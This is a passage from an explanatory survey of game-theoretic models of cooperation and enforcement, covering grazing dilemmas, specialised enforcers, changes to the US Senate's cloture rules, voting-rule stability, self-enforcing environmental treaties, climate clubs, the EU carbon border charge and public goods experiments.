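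The worst treatment leaves each herder with 0, so the theorem also covers unfair arrangements that give both more than that. Suppose A overgrazes alone every other season, and both restrain in the others. A averages 10.5 and B averages 4.5. If any departure leads both to overgraze for good, B does best to accept this as long as *δ* is at least about 0.35. Repetition can therefore enforce an unfair rule as well as a fair one, and the theorem doesn't predict which the herders will follow.

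### Neighbours or police

Repetition can also give the guard a reason to act. Suppose he gains 0.5 in every season in which both herders restrain, perhaps because the stream stays clean, and the herders stop restraining for good if he ever fails to fine an overgrazer. Fining lowers his payoff by 1 now but preserves future gains worth 0.5*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so he does it if *δ* is at least 2/3. Only the guard has to care about the future, since the herders restrain however impatient they are because anyone who overgrazes pays 2 in the same season.

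After the guard collects the fine, the herders should go back to restraint. If they also punished the offender by overgrazing permanently, the guard would have no clean stream to protect and would not spend 1 to collect the fine. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) builds a general theory of this trade-off between community enforcement, in which neighbours withdraw cooperation, and specialised enforcement, in which designated people punish offenders.

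In the small-group version of their model, a group has *k* + 1 members. A contribution of *x* costs the giver *x* and brings every other member a benefit *f*(*x*). If all are producers, the most they can sustain satisfies *x* = *δk f*(*x*), since a producer who stops saves *x* in every period and loses the others' contributions from the next period on. One member can instead become an enforcer, who spends *y* to hurt an offender by *g*(*y*). If everyone returns to normal after a single punishment, the most they can sustain satisfies

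*x* = *g*(*y*) and *y* = *δk f*(*x*)/(1 − *δ*).

The enforcer is willing to spend this much because he pays once to protect the benefits of every later period.

Suppose *f*(*x*) is 2√*x*, *δ* is 0.2, and each unit the enforcer spends costs the offender 1. The formulas give these results.

| | 3 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|
| **Each contribution, no enforcer** | 0.64 | 64 |
| **Each contribution, one enforcer** | 1 | 100 |
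| **Total payoff, no enforcer** | 7.68 | 5,376 |
| **Total payoff, one enforcer** | 6 | 6,000 |

An enforcer raises the other members' contributions in both the small and the large group, but he stops contributing himself. On balance, the large group gains and the small group loses. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that specialised enforcers are worth having when the group is large, when its members are patient, or when punishment is effective.

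In one model of cooperation, if every unit of an enforcer's effort costs the offender at least one unit, the group does best to leave punishment entirely to the enforcer. Withdrawing cooperation would hurt the offender, but it would reduce the enforcer's punishment by at least as much. When the enforcer's punishment is less effective, the group does best to combine it with another penalty, either making the offender contribute more than the others for a while or cutting off his access to the benefits of cooperation. This fits Greif's comparison of the Maghribi traders, who relied on one another's refusal to deal with cheats, with their Genoese rivals, who relied more on public institutions. Greif argued that the Genoese system proved more efficient as trade expanded.

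Enforcers also limit the damage from mistakes. If neighbours stop cooperating for good after any breach, one careless act can end cooperation. With an enforcer, cooperation ends only if the enforcer also fails to respond. If the chance of a careless breach is one in a hundred each season, and the enforcer independently overlooks one breach in a hundred, cooperation ends about once in ten thousand seasons. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention accounts of Somalia in which small offences started major feuds when there was no strong state.

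In an extension of the model, enforcers form a hierarchy. Police officers fear their superiors, and the officials at the top fear that the public will stop cooperating, so the chain of guards ends with the producers, much as Hurwicz's ends with the voters. Cooperation survives an officer's failure to punish as long as someone above him acts. The threat of lost cooperation can also stop officials from robbing the people they police, but only if the public can detect robbery as easily as a failure to punish.

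## Rules that change while the game is played

The producers and officials in these models decide whether to follow a rule, but the rule stays the same. People also rewrite rules while living under them, and those who would gain from a new rule often get to decide whether the old one permits the change. The United States Senate has publicly changed its rules this way several times.

### How the Senate changes its rules

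A simple majority can pass a bill in the Senate, but a minority can keep it from reaching a vote by refusing to end debate, which is called a filibuster. Ending debate, a step called cloture, takes three-fifths of all senators, or 60 when no seat is vacant. The Senate sets this threshold itself, because the Constitution lets each chamber determine its own rules. In 1806, possibly by accident, the Senate dropped the motion that let a majority end debate. From then until 1917, ending debate took unanimous consent.

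Shepsle explains how two of the Senate's rules protect the 60-vote threshold. Under Rule V, the rules continue from one Congress to the next unless senators change them in the way the rules provide. Under Rule XXII, ending debate on a change to the rules takes two-thirds of those voting, which is 67 votes if all 100 senators vote.

Reformers have long argued that a new Congress may adopt its rules by simple majority. In 1975 Senator James Pearson moved to take up a proposal for a lower cloture threshold and to immediately end debate on taking it up. Senator James Allen objected that the Senate couldn't follow a procedure contained in a motion it had not yet adopted. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, presiding, answered that senators had shown their will by setting aside an earlier objection to the motion. The dispute ended in a compromise that set the present thresholds.

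Since then, Senate majorities have changed how the rules apply more quickly, by overturning rulings of the presiding officer. Democrats did this on 21 November 2013, and from then on a simple majority could end debate on any nomination except one to the Supreme Court. *Majority Cloture for Nominations* (Congressional Research Service, 2013) points out that the text of Rule XXII did not change. On 6 April 2017 Republicans extended the new reading to Supreme Court nominations, by 52 votes to 48.

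Republicans used the method again in September 2025 to let a simple majority confirm many of the president's nominees in one group. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes the steps. After a cloture vote failed, the majority voted to reconsider it, because opponents can't then debate an appeal without limit. A senator claimed that cloture needed only a simple majority. The presiding officer ruled that it needed three-fifths, the senator appealed, and a majority overturned the ruling. The vote on 11 September was 53 to 45 along party lines, according to Ballotpedia's *Senate Republicans invoke nuclear option to change nomination rules* (2025). The first group had 48 nominees.

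Shepsle wrote before any of these three changes, but his argument applies to them. A self-governing group can't commit itself to its own rules, because "there is no bond to post, no hostage to give". Schelling's house buyer could bind himself because the man who took his bet might refuse to release him. Senators have nobody like that, because only they can hold a majority to Rule XXII, and a majority of them want to break it.

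### Why the 60-vote threshold is still there

Most bills still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, which Greene describes as enough to override the rules but too few to end a filibuster (2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). On 1 December, they re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish the 60-vote threshold. Asked about the threshold that day, Schumer said only that the party's senators would discuss it "at great length" (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*). Three days later, they were still weighing five approaches (Independent Voter News, 2026, *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?*).

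Shepsle attributes such restraint to senators' uncertainty about which future bills a lower threshold would let through. Suppose that nothing passes while the threshold stands. Without it, a party gains 10 in each year it has the majority and loses 12 in each year its opponents do. A majority party that scraps the threshold now gains 10 this year and, if it expects to have the majority in half of all later years, expects to lose an average of 1 in each of them. Its discounted total is 10 − *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is negative when the discount factor *δ* is above 10/11. A patient majority therefore keeps the threshold, provided that it expects its opponents to do the same when they have the majority.

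A hostile president strengthens the case for waiting, because vetoes eliminate the immediate gain of 10. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, expects no decisive fight before the 2028 election because President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. Mesa also describes a smaller reform that follows the written procedure and needs 67 votes. It would keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority, and it would cut floor time after cloture from 30 hours to 12.

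### Voting rules that a group would keep

The Senate's position raises a general question about which voting rules would survive a vote held under those same rules. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson proposed a test in 2004. Suppose a proposal for change passes if at least *s* members vote for it. Each member has a fixed probability of favouring a proposal and wants to get his way as often as possible. The rule *s* is self-stable if no other rule *s*′ is better than *s* in the eyes of *s* or more members:

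#{*i* : *U*ᵢ(*s*′) > *U*ᵢ(*s*)} < *s* for every *s*′,

where *U*ᵢ(*s*) is how often member *i* gets his way under *s*, and # counts the members who satisfy the condition.

A hypothetical committee of five has two eager members, who favour every proposal, and three cautious members, who each favour half of the proposals, independently of one another. The table gives the chance that a member gets his way on a proposal.

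| Votes needed to pass | Eager member | Cautious member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 62.5% |

Simple majority rule is not self-stable here, because all three cautious members would rather require four votes, and three votes are enough to make the change. Once the committee requires four, only the two eager members want a lower threshold, so the rule stays. Unanimity would not last either, because all five members prefer a threshold of four to unanimity.

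Barberà and Jackson also consider pairs of rules, which they call constitutions, with one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Suppose a third eager member replaces one of the cautious ones, so that three members now want to lower the threshold from four to three. It falls if changing it takes three votes, but not if changing it takes four. The Senate's written rules are in effect a constitution of 60 and 67. Since 2013, majorities have shown that the second threshold is in practice a simple majority, so the filibuster lasts only while fewer than half of the senators are willing to vote it out.

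Shepsle calls it a question of terminology whether a Senate that changes its voting threshold remains the same institution. It could under Hurwicz's definition, which treats an institution as a family of game forms, as Carmona (2002) reports in *On the Notion of Social Institutions*. A Senate that requires 60 votes and one that requires 51 could belong to the same family. Carmona himself prefers to define an institution as a family of strategies. A legal code would then consist of all the strategies in which officials punish illegal acts, whatever people choose to do within the law. Neither definition explains what moves a society from one member of the family to another.

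### Slow changes in the background

Theorists who describe institutions as equilibria find it hard to explain why institutions change. In an equilibrium nobody gains by acting differently, so change seems possible only from outside. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Avner Greif and David Laitin (2004) answer that an institution has side effects, which can slowly alter the conditions that keep it going. They call such a condition a quasi-parameter. A theorist can hold it fixed when asking whether people will follow the institution this year, but has to let it vary when asking whether the institution will last.

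The herders' conditional plan can illustrate this. Suppose each gives next season half the weight of this one, and restraint makes them richer, so that each year they have more animals they could put out. A herder who overgrazed alone would earn 11 in the first season, 12 in the second, and so on. Lasting restraint is worth 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 to each, so neither gains by cheating until the eleventh season, when overgrazing alone would earn 21. An observer would see the agreement kept for ten seasons, even as the weight on the future needed to sustain it rose from 1/11 to 1/2. Greif and Laitin call such an institution self-undermining. If the temptation shrank instead, the agreement would hold in a wider range of conditions, and they would call it self-reinforcing.

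The example works only if the herders don't foresee that restraint will collapse. If they knew it would collapse in the eleventh season, the agreement would unravel from the start, as it does when herders know which season is their last. Greif and Laitin therefore assume that people overlook or misunderstand changes in quasi-parameters. They add that people have limited attention, and that even those who notice a change may keep behaving as before because they expect everyone else to.

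Their main historical case compares medieval Genoa and Venice. Genoa's leading clans formed a common government around 1096 and kept the peace because each clan's armed strength deterred the others. Peace increased trade, which made control of the city more valuable. The clans fortified their quarters, built networks of clients and taught their members to avenge insults. From 1154 a threat from the emperor Frederick Barbarossa held them together. When civil wars in Germany removed that threat in 1164, Genoa fell into a long civil war, although it had been peaceful without any such threat before 1154.

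In 1194 the Genoese clans agreed to hire a *podestà*, an outsider who governed for a year with his own soldiers. He received his high pay at the end of his term. A clan that seized the city would have had no reason to pay him, so his threat to side against any clan that tried was credible. But the clans still had reason to arm in case the balance of power failed, and the arrangement eventually collapsed.

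Venice's clans expected one another to unite against any clan that tried to take over, and the city's rules gave them little reason to prepare for a fight. All the important clans shared in the offices and profits. To choose the Doge, the head of the city, Venice drew a committee of thirty by lot and then held nine more rounds of lots and selection. No committee could include more than one member of a family. Clans had less to gain from private armies and mattered less over time, which made the arrangement more secure.

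The comparison shows persuasively how two peaceful arrangements can differ in less visible ways. It is weaker evidence that the arrangements caused the later difference, because the cities also started from different positions. Greif and Laitin suggest that Venice's institutions probably owed something to the older office of Doge, a more equal balance among the clans and a series of able leaders. Those advantages might have kept Venice peaceful under other rules too.

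### Why equilibrium models miss gradual change

In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2021), the philosophers Emrah Aydinonat and Petri Ylikoski find the quasi-parameter ingenious but call it a placeholder that leaves most of the explanation to be supplied. The model doesn't identify in advance which conditions will shift, so a historian has to find that out case by case. In the study of Genoa, they think the historical details provide the explanation and the formal model could be removed without losing much.

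They call the wider problem "endogeneity blindness" and trace it to what theorists choose to explain. A theorist who asks why money or property exists at all has little use for the history of a particular currency or law. The theorist therefore ignores existing institutions and assumes that people are all alike, agree on what the rules mean, and follow them. Under these assumptions, only an outside shock can disturb the equilibrium. The method therefore divides history into calm periods and sudden crises, which may not match what happened.

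Aydinonat and Ylikoski recommend restoring these details and cite a model by Henry Farrell and Adrienne Héritier as an example. In it, member states write the European Union's treaties but can't foresee every case, so the Parliament, the Council and the Commission bargain over what the ambiguous passages mean. The informal practices they settle on shape the next round of treaty writing, and the rules change a little at a time, without any shock. The Senate fits this account well, since its majorities changed cloture by reinterpreting the rule without amending its text. But a model with such particular actors, powers and ambiguities may apply to only one institution.

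### Enforcement that rises with defection

Another approach uses a general model in which people's conduct changes the payoffs. In *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025) study a large population whose members meet in pairs and either cooperate or defect. The strength of enforcement, *β*, is between 0 and 1. It rises when defection is common and falls when defection is rare. The table shows one player's payoff.

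| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | *S* + *ηβT* |
| **Player defects** | (1 − *β*)*T* | 0 |

Without enforcement, a player who defects against a cooperator gets *T*, and the cooperator gets *S*. Enforcement takes *βT* from the defector, but there is no penalty when both players defect. *η* measures how well enforcement is aimed. When *η* is positive, it works like the share of the penalty that goes to the wronged partner. When it is negative, enforcement also lowers cooperators' payoffs.

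Let *x* be the share of cooperators. Their average advantage over defectors is

*π*_C − *π*_D = *x*[1 − (1 − *β*)*T*] + (1 − *x*)(*S* + *ηβT*),

and two equations describe how the population and the enforcement change over time:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*π*_C − *π*_D)

d*β*/d*t* = *β*(1 − *β*)(1 − *x* − *θx*).

In the first, cooperation spreads when it has a higher payoff than defection. In the second, defectors raise enforcement and cooperators lower it, and *θ* is the strength of the cooperators' effect relative to the defectors'. If *θ* is 1, enforcement rises whenever fewer than half the population cooperate.

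The kind of game people play depends on *β*. If (1 − *β*)*T* is above 1, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. If *S* + *ηβT* is below 0, a player loses by cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when both are true, Chicken when only the first is, and a stag hunt when only the second is. When neither is true, cooperation is dominant, and theorists call this a harmony game. Ke and colleagues trace what happens starting from a prisoner's dilemma with *T* = 2, *S* = −0.6 and *θ* = 1.

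| *η* | Game as *β* rises from 0 to 1 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | prisoner's dilemma; stag hunt above 0.5 | all defect under maximum enforcement |
| 0.4 | prisoner's dilemma; stag hunt above 0.5; harmony above 0.75 | cooperation and enforcement keep rising and falling |
| 0.6 | prisoner's dilemma; harmony above 0.5 | steady cycles that repeat |
| 0.8 | prisoner's dilemma; Chicken above 0.375; harmony above 0.5 | half cooperate, with *β* at 4/9 |

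In the second row, enforcement increases while most people defect. Once *β* passes 0.75, cooperation is dominant and spreads. When more than half the population cooperate, enforcement weakens, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and defection returns. In the first row, enforcement is at full strength but has no effect, because two defectors incur no penalty and a lone cooperator still loses 0.2.

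The herders' game fits this model if one divides its payoffs by 10, which gives *T* = 1.1 and *S* = −0.1. Ke and colleagues show that a steady mix of cooperation and enforcement is stable only if *η* exceeds *S*/(1 − *T*), which is 1 for these payoffs. Since *η* can't be greater than 1, a population of such herders would never settle into partial restraint. Ostrom's constant fine of 2, by contrast, keeps restraint dominant because it doesn't fall when the herders cooperate.

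When the population does settle, the share of cooperators is 1/(1 + *θ*), where *θ* sets how enforcement adjusts. A greater temptation to defect brings heavier enforcement but leaves this share unchanged. Only a lower *θ* could raise it, and nobody in the model can change *θ*.

### What these models still hold fixed

Ke and colleagues let their model determine the strength of enforcement, but *T*, *S*, *η*, *θ* and the two equations stay the same throughout. Nobody in the model decides how strictly to enforce or gives up any payoff to do so, which leaves out enforcers who might prefer not to enforce. A theorist could add a third equation in which *θ* responds to events, but that equation would need its own constants. Barberà and Jackson let members choose the voting threshold but hold fixed how often each member favours change, though a new threshold might alter which proposals people make.

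Ostrom's layers of rules have the same limit. Kingston and Caballero (2008) explain in *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change* that her scheme has room for a layer above constitutions, such as the rules by which people fight a civil war, and that only physical constraints remain at the top. They also cite Hodgson's objection that even at that level people need some earlier institution, such as language.

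A model of the Senate could let senators choose both the threshold for cloture and the threshold for changing it. It would still assume that the losing side accepts a majority's vote on an appeal as final. In 2013, 2017 and 2025, the minority objected to each new reading of Rule XXII, and the Senate went on working under it.

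## Treaties between states that no court can compel

A senator who dislikes a new reading of Rule XXII is still bound by it, but a state can refuse to sign a treaty and can usually withdraw from one by giving notice. No authority above states can fine them, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that its members' own incentives must keep it going. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how much such a treaty can achieve.

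### How many countries sign

Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 1 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.4. Cutting leaves a country 0.6 worse off than polluting would, whatever the others do, so polluting is the dominant strategy. But if 190 countries all cut, each gains 190 × 0.4 − 1 = 75, so this is the herders' dilemma with many more players.

A simple version of Barrett's model has three stages. Each country decides whether to sign, the signatories decide together whether to cut pollution, and then the outsiders decide separately. Outsiders always pollute. Signatories gain by cutting only if 0.4 times their number exceeds 1, so there must be at least three of them.

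| Signatories | Do they cut? | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | yes | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 190 | yes | 75 | no outsiders |

If one of three signatories left, the other two would stop cutting, because each would lose 0.2 by continuing. The leaver's payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0, so no signatory leaves. A fourth country gets 1.2 by staying out and 0.6 by signing, so it stays out. For the same reason, one member would leave a treaty of four. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, uses "internal stability" to mean that no member has a reason to leave.

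Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, note that with these proportions the treaty has three members no matter how many countries there are, as long as there are at least three. With 190 countries, the treaty captures 3/190 of the possible gain, or less than 2%. The theory doesn't determine which three will sign. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, since one signature alone changes nothing.

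In general, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above 1/*b*, where *b* is the benefit each cut brings to every country. If *b* were 0.011, 91 countries would sign and capture nearly half of the possible gain. But full cooperation would then be worth only 1.09 to each country, compared with 75 before. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett calls it depressing that cooperation is often harder when there is more to gain from it.

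Countries deal with one another year after year, so the folk theorem suggests that they could sustain full cooperation if they are patient. Barrett objects that countries can renegotiate and, like the herders after a breach, would do better to resume cooperating than to keep punishing. If one of the 190 stopped cutting and the other 189 stopped in response, each of the 189 would give up 74.6 a year. His 1994 paper includes a repeated game that allows for renegotiation, and its results are as pessimistic as those of the model without repetition.

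### Trade as the penalty

Governments can look for a penalty outside the treaty's own subject. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, had no effective penalty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in 2008–12 was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its next limit, so it could insist on a generous one. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its Kyoto target.

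Trade agreements are easier to enforce than pollution agreements because a country can restrict trade with one violator but cannot withhold cleaner air from one country alone. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on steel imports, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled against them. The panel could not make the United States obey, but its ruling allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, due to start less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU tariffs would have begun.

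The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to limit their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. It also banned trade between members and non-members in these chemicals and in products containing them.

The earlier example can show what a trade ban does. Suppose there are ten countries and trade with each partner is worth 0.25. Members must cut pollution and may trade only with one another, so outsiders can trade only among themselves.

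| Other countries already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 2.65 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| 9 | 5.25 | 3.60 |

A country does better by joining once six of the other nine have joined, so the tipping point is seven members. A treaty with six members would lose them one after another, while a treaty with seven would grow to ten. In one equilibrium nobody joins and each country gets 2.25, and in the other everybody joins and each gets 5.25. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same process under the Montreal Protocol, where each new member shrank the refrigerant market open to countries outside the treaty.

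A treaty can also make it safe to sign early by taking effect only once seven countries have signed. If too few sign, the signatories owe nothing. If six others have signed, the seventh country raises its payoff from 2.25 to 3.30 by signing. Barrett and Dannenberg say that the Montreal Protocol achieved coordination through such a minimum.

Countries could always have refused to buy one another's chemicals, so on Basu's view the Protocol only moved them to a better equilibrium of a game they were already playing. A theorist who takes the trade ban as given would say that it turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. On either view, governments needed reason to expect that enough others would join.

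Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations has ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. By 2009, 196 governments had done so. Members never had to impose the treaty's ban on trade with non-members, because the threat was enough. Barrett considers the threat credible because a ban would also have protected the members, whose cuts would otherwise have shifted production to countries outside the treaty. When Russia seemed likely to break the rules, the other members threatened to restrict its trade too, and the threat worked.

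Membership figures alone don't show how much the ban contributed, because rich members also paid poorer ones to take part, through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. A 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which Barrett and Dannenberg cite, provides better evidence. He found that, because of the trade restriction, early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt the treaty.

### Nordhaus's climate club

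*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a similar arrangement for greenhouse gases. Members would keep their domestic carbon price, the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, at or above an agreed minimum, and would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it uses another relationship, trade, to change the payoffs of the climate game. An internal penalty, such as cutting emissions less when others cut less, leaves those payoffs unchanged.

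His model divides the world into 15 regions and estimates what each would gain or lose from emission cuts, climate damage and tariffs. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, and eleven tariffs, from 0% to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, a computer searched for a stable coalition, meaning that no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving it.

In one example, the minimum price is $25 and all the other high-income countries have joined. The table shows the United States' net gain or loss in billions of dollars a year.

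| | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| **4% tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The change comes entirely from trade. The United States gains 36.7 as a member from its tariffs on the countries still outside, and loses 15.6 as an outsider to the members' tariffs. Nordhaus relies on estimates that a country gains from small tariffs if nobody retaliates. If those estimates are right, members would profit from punishing outsiders, so the threat is credible.

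No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, every region joined once the tariff reached about 2%. At $50, a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gain. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. With middling tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariffs.

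The highest carbon price fails because a higher target makes joining much more expensive, while the loss from the tariff stays the same. Suppose a country bears a tenth of the world's climate damage. Acting alone, it would set its carbon price at a tenth of the efficient level. Joining would then mean raising that price from $2.50 to $25 under the lower target, or from $10 to $100 under the higher one, and the cost of cutting emissions climbs steeply as the price rises.

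Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, the European Union joined in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa, whose economy is especially carbon-intensive, in 45%. When Nordhaus started the model from Kyoto's original group of countries with no penalty for leaving, the coalition collapsed in every simulation.

### What happens if outsiders hit back

Nordhaus assumes that governments would first amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, since countries refrain from imposing tariffs only because they expect others to retaliate.

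In the ten-country example, the incentive to join depends on whether outsiders retaliate. Suppose that members can tax outsiders' goods without retaliation. Trade with an outsider is then worth 0.35 to a member instead of 0.25, and an outsider loses 0.1 by trading with a member. A country that joins alone gains 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 from its tariffs and loses 0.6 by cutting pollution, so it is better off joining. The advantage of joining grows as others join, so joining is a dominant strategy. If outsiders respond with tariffs that eliminate both sides' gains from trade, the payoffs return to those in the ten-country table, and a country benefits from joining only after six others have joined.

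Barrett and Dannenberg prove that with retaliation the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so a government that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will find it safer to stay out. If trade matters too little, there is no tipping point. None of the ten countries would ever gain by joining if each trading partner were worth less than about 0.067. Barrett and Dannenberg add that one can't tell from Nordhaus's computer search whether the club it finds is the only equilibrium or whether an empty club is another.

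They also had groups of five students play a game with retaliation. When any one player could commit the group to linking trade with the public good, 15 of the 19 groups that tried it reached the good equilibrium if trade was valuable. Fewer than half did if trade was worth less. The students had only a modest payment at stake, but they had the advantage of knowing every payoff exactly.

Trade law is another obstacle. Nordhaus concedes that a tariff on all of a country's goods would conflict with existing treaties, and he wants governments to accept such a tariff only if the climate benefits justify the danger to open trade. Barrett asks who would decide what each country owes, and warns that blunt tariffs in support of an unfair agreement might only start a trade war. He wrote in 1999 that even the Montreal ban probably violated trade law's principle of non-discrimination, but that no country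 had complained.

### The European Union's border charge

The EU now links trade to climate policy without a treaty. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) puts an emissions fee on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). The fee is meant to make foreign producers face the same carbon costs as EU producers when they sell in the EU, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*. It has been fully in force since January 2026 and replaces the free emission permits that used to shield European industry (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026).

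On 1 December 2026 negotiators for the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the charge. A Council of the EU press release, also titled *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), describes the charge as a tool to prevent carbon leakage (the shift of emissions to countries with weaker rules) and promote decarbonisation worldwide. From 1 January 2028, the deal would extend the charge to 417 products further down the supply chain, according to The News International's *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee to 417* (2026).

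This is much closer to what Nordhaus calls a carbon duty than to his club's tariff. He expected carbon duties to do little to make countries join, because they apply only to the emissions in traded goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a duty on electricity would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

The border charge may still give other governments a reason to price carbon. Suppose the EU carbon price is €80 a tonne and a foreign steelmaker pays €30 at home. The EU would have to charge €50 a tonne at the border to equalize costs. If the steelmaker's government raised its own price to €80, it would collect that €50 itself. But steel used at home doesn't face the border charge, so the government might raise the price only for exporters.

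Other countries have mostly objected to the EU acting alone. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes repeated protests from India and South Africa, and calls at the COP30 climate conference in Brazil for talks on climate-related trade restrictions. Its author, Alfonso Medinilla, thinks the charge raises real barriers for poorer countries but may favour those that can invest in low-carbon industry. These responses are milder than the retaliation in Barrett and Dannenberg's model. The charge has applied in full for less than a year, too short a time to show whether it will change other countries' carbon prices.

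### Do treaties only record what states would have done?

States keep most of their treaties, although few treaties specify a punishment for breaking them. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded in the 1990s that enforcement matters little. They thought most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of means, or unexpected social and economic change, and that advice, openness and financial help work better than penalties.

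Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states choose which treaties to sign, so a good record of compliance may mean that the treaties require little. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier pieces. The relevant measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

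In one model, two states would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty, and they discount the future by 5% a period. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if a breach brings back high tariffs for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

The history of arms control and trade partly supports Downs and colleagues. The first agreement on strategic missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based launchers at existing levels, and the second allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Neither had much enforcement. Trade agreements have gone deeper, and their enforcement has grown stronger. Under the old rules either party to a dispute could block a ruling, but under the WTO retaliation goes ahead unless the members unanimously reject it. Downs and colleagues admit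 that some later arms treaties made large cuts without strong enforcement, but they attribute this to the collapse of the Soviet system. That explanation is plausible, though it is hard to establish what states would have done without the treaties.

Barrett thinks both sides overlook participation. A state has to comply only with treaties it belongs to, so one that finds a treaty too demanding can stay out or withdraw without breaking any rule. In the example with 190 countries, the three signatories comply perfectly while the other 187 keep polluting. Barrett argues that deterring withdrawal is harder than deterring breaches. The worst breach a member would want to commit is to behave as if it had left, so a penalty that is credible and large enough to keep it in the treaty will also deter smaller breaches.

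Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties. Most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification, and Downs and colleagues cite a study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler that concluded the treaty codified reductions polluters were already willing to make. They also quote Barrett, who suggested in 1994 that the treaty may not have added much to what countries would have achieved separately. By 2008 Barrett held that it had "made a huge difference", though he granted that conditions were unusually favourable. The damage from ozone loss was large, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements.

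These judgements are compatible if they apply to different periods. The early cuts are evidence about the countries that led the negotiations, which may well have been ready to act anyway. Over the following decade, governments repeatedly amended and tightened the treaty, and it came to cover poorer countries that had made no such plans. Wagner's finding also counts against the view that the treaty merely recorded intentions, because a country only recording its own plans would have had no reason to respond to the trade restriction as others joined.

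## Experiments on penalties and on rules without penalties

Nobody can observe how much states would have polluted in the 1990s without the Montreal Protocol. In a laboratory, though, researchers can have some people play a game with a penalty and others play it without one, then compare what they do.

### The public goods game

Much of this research uses the public goods game, a version of the herders' dilemma with more players and a sliding scale of choices. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) describes an experiment in which 112 students played the game in groups of four. In each period every student received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to a common project. Each token given paid 0.4 to every member of the group, including the giver. The group therefore received 1.6 in total, but the giver lost 0.6 whatever the others did, so giving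 nothing was the dominant strategy. Each student earned 32 if all four gave everything and 20 if nobody gave. A student who gave nothing while the others gave everything earned 44, and the others earned 24 each.

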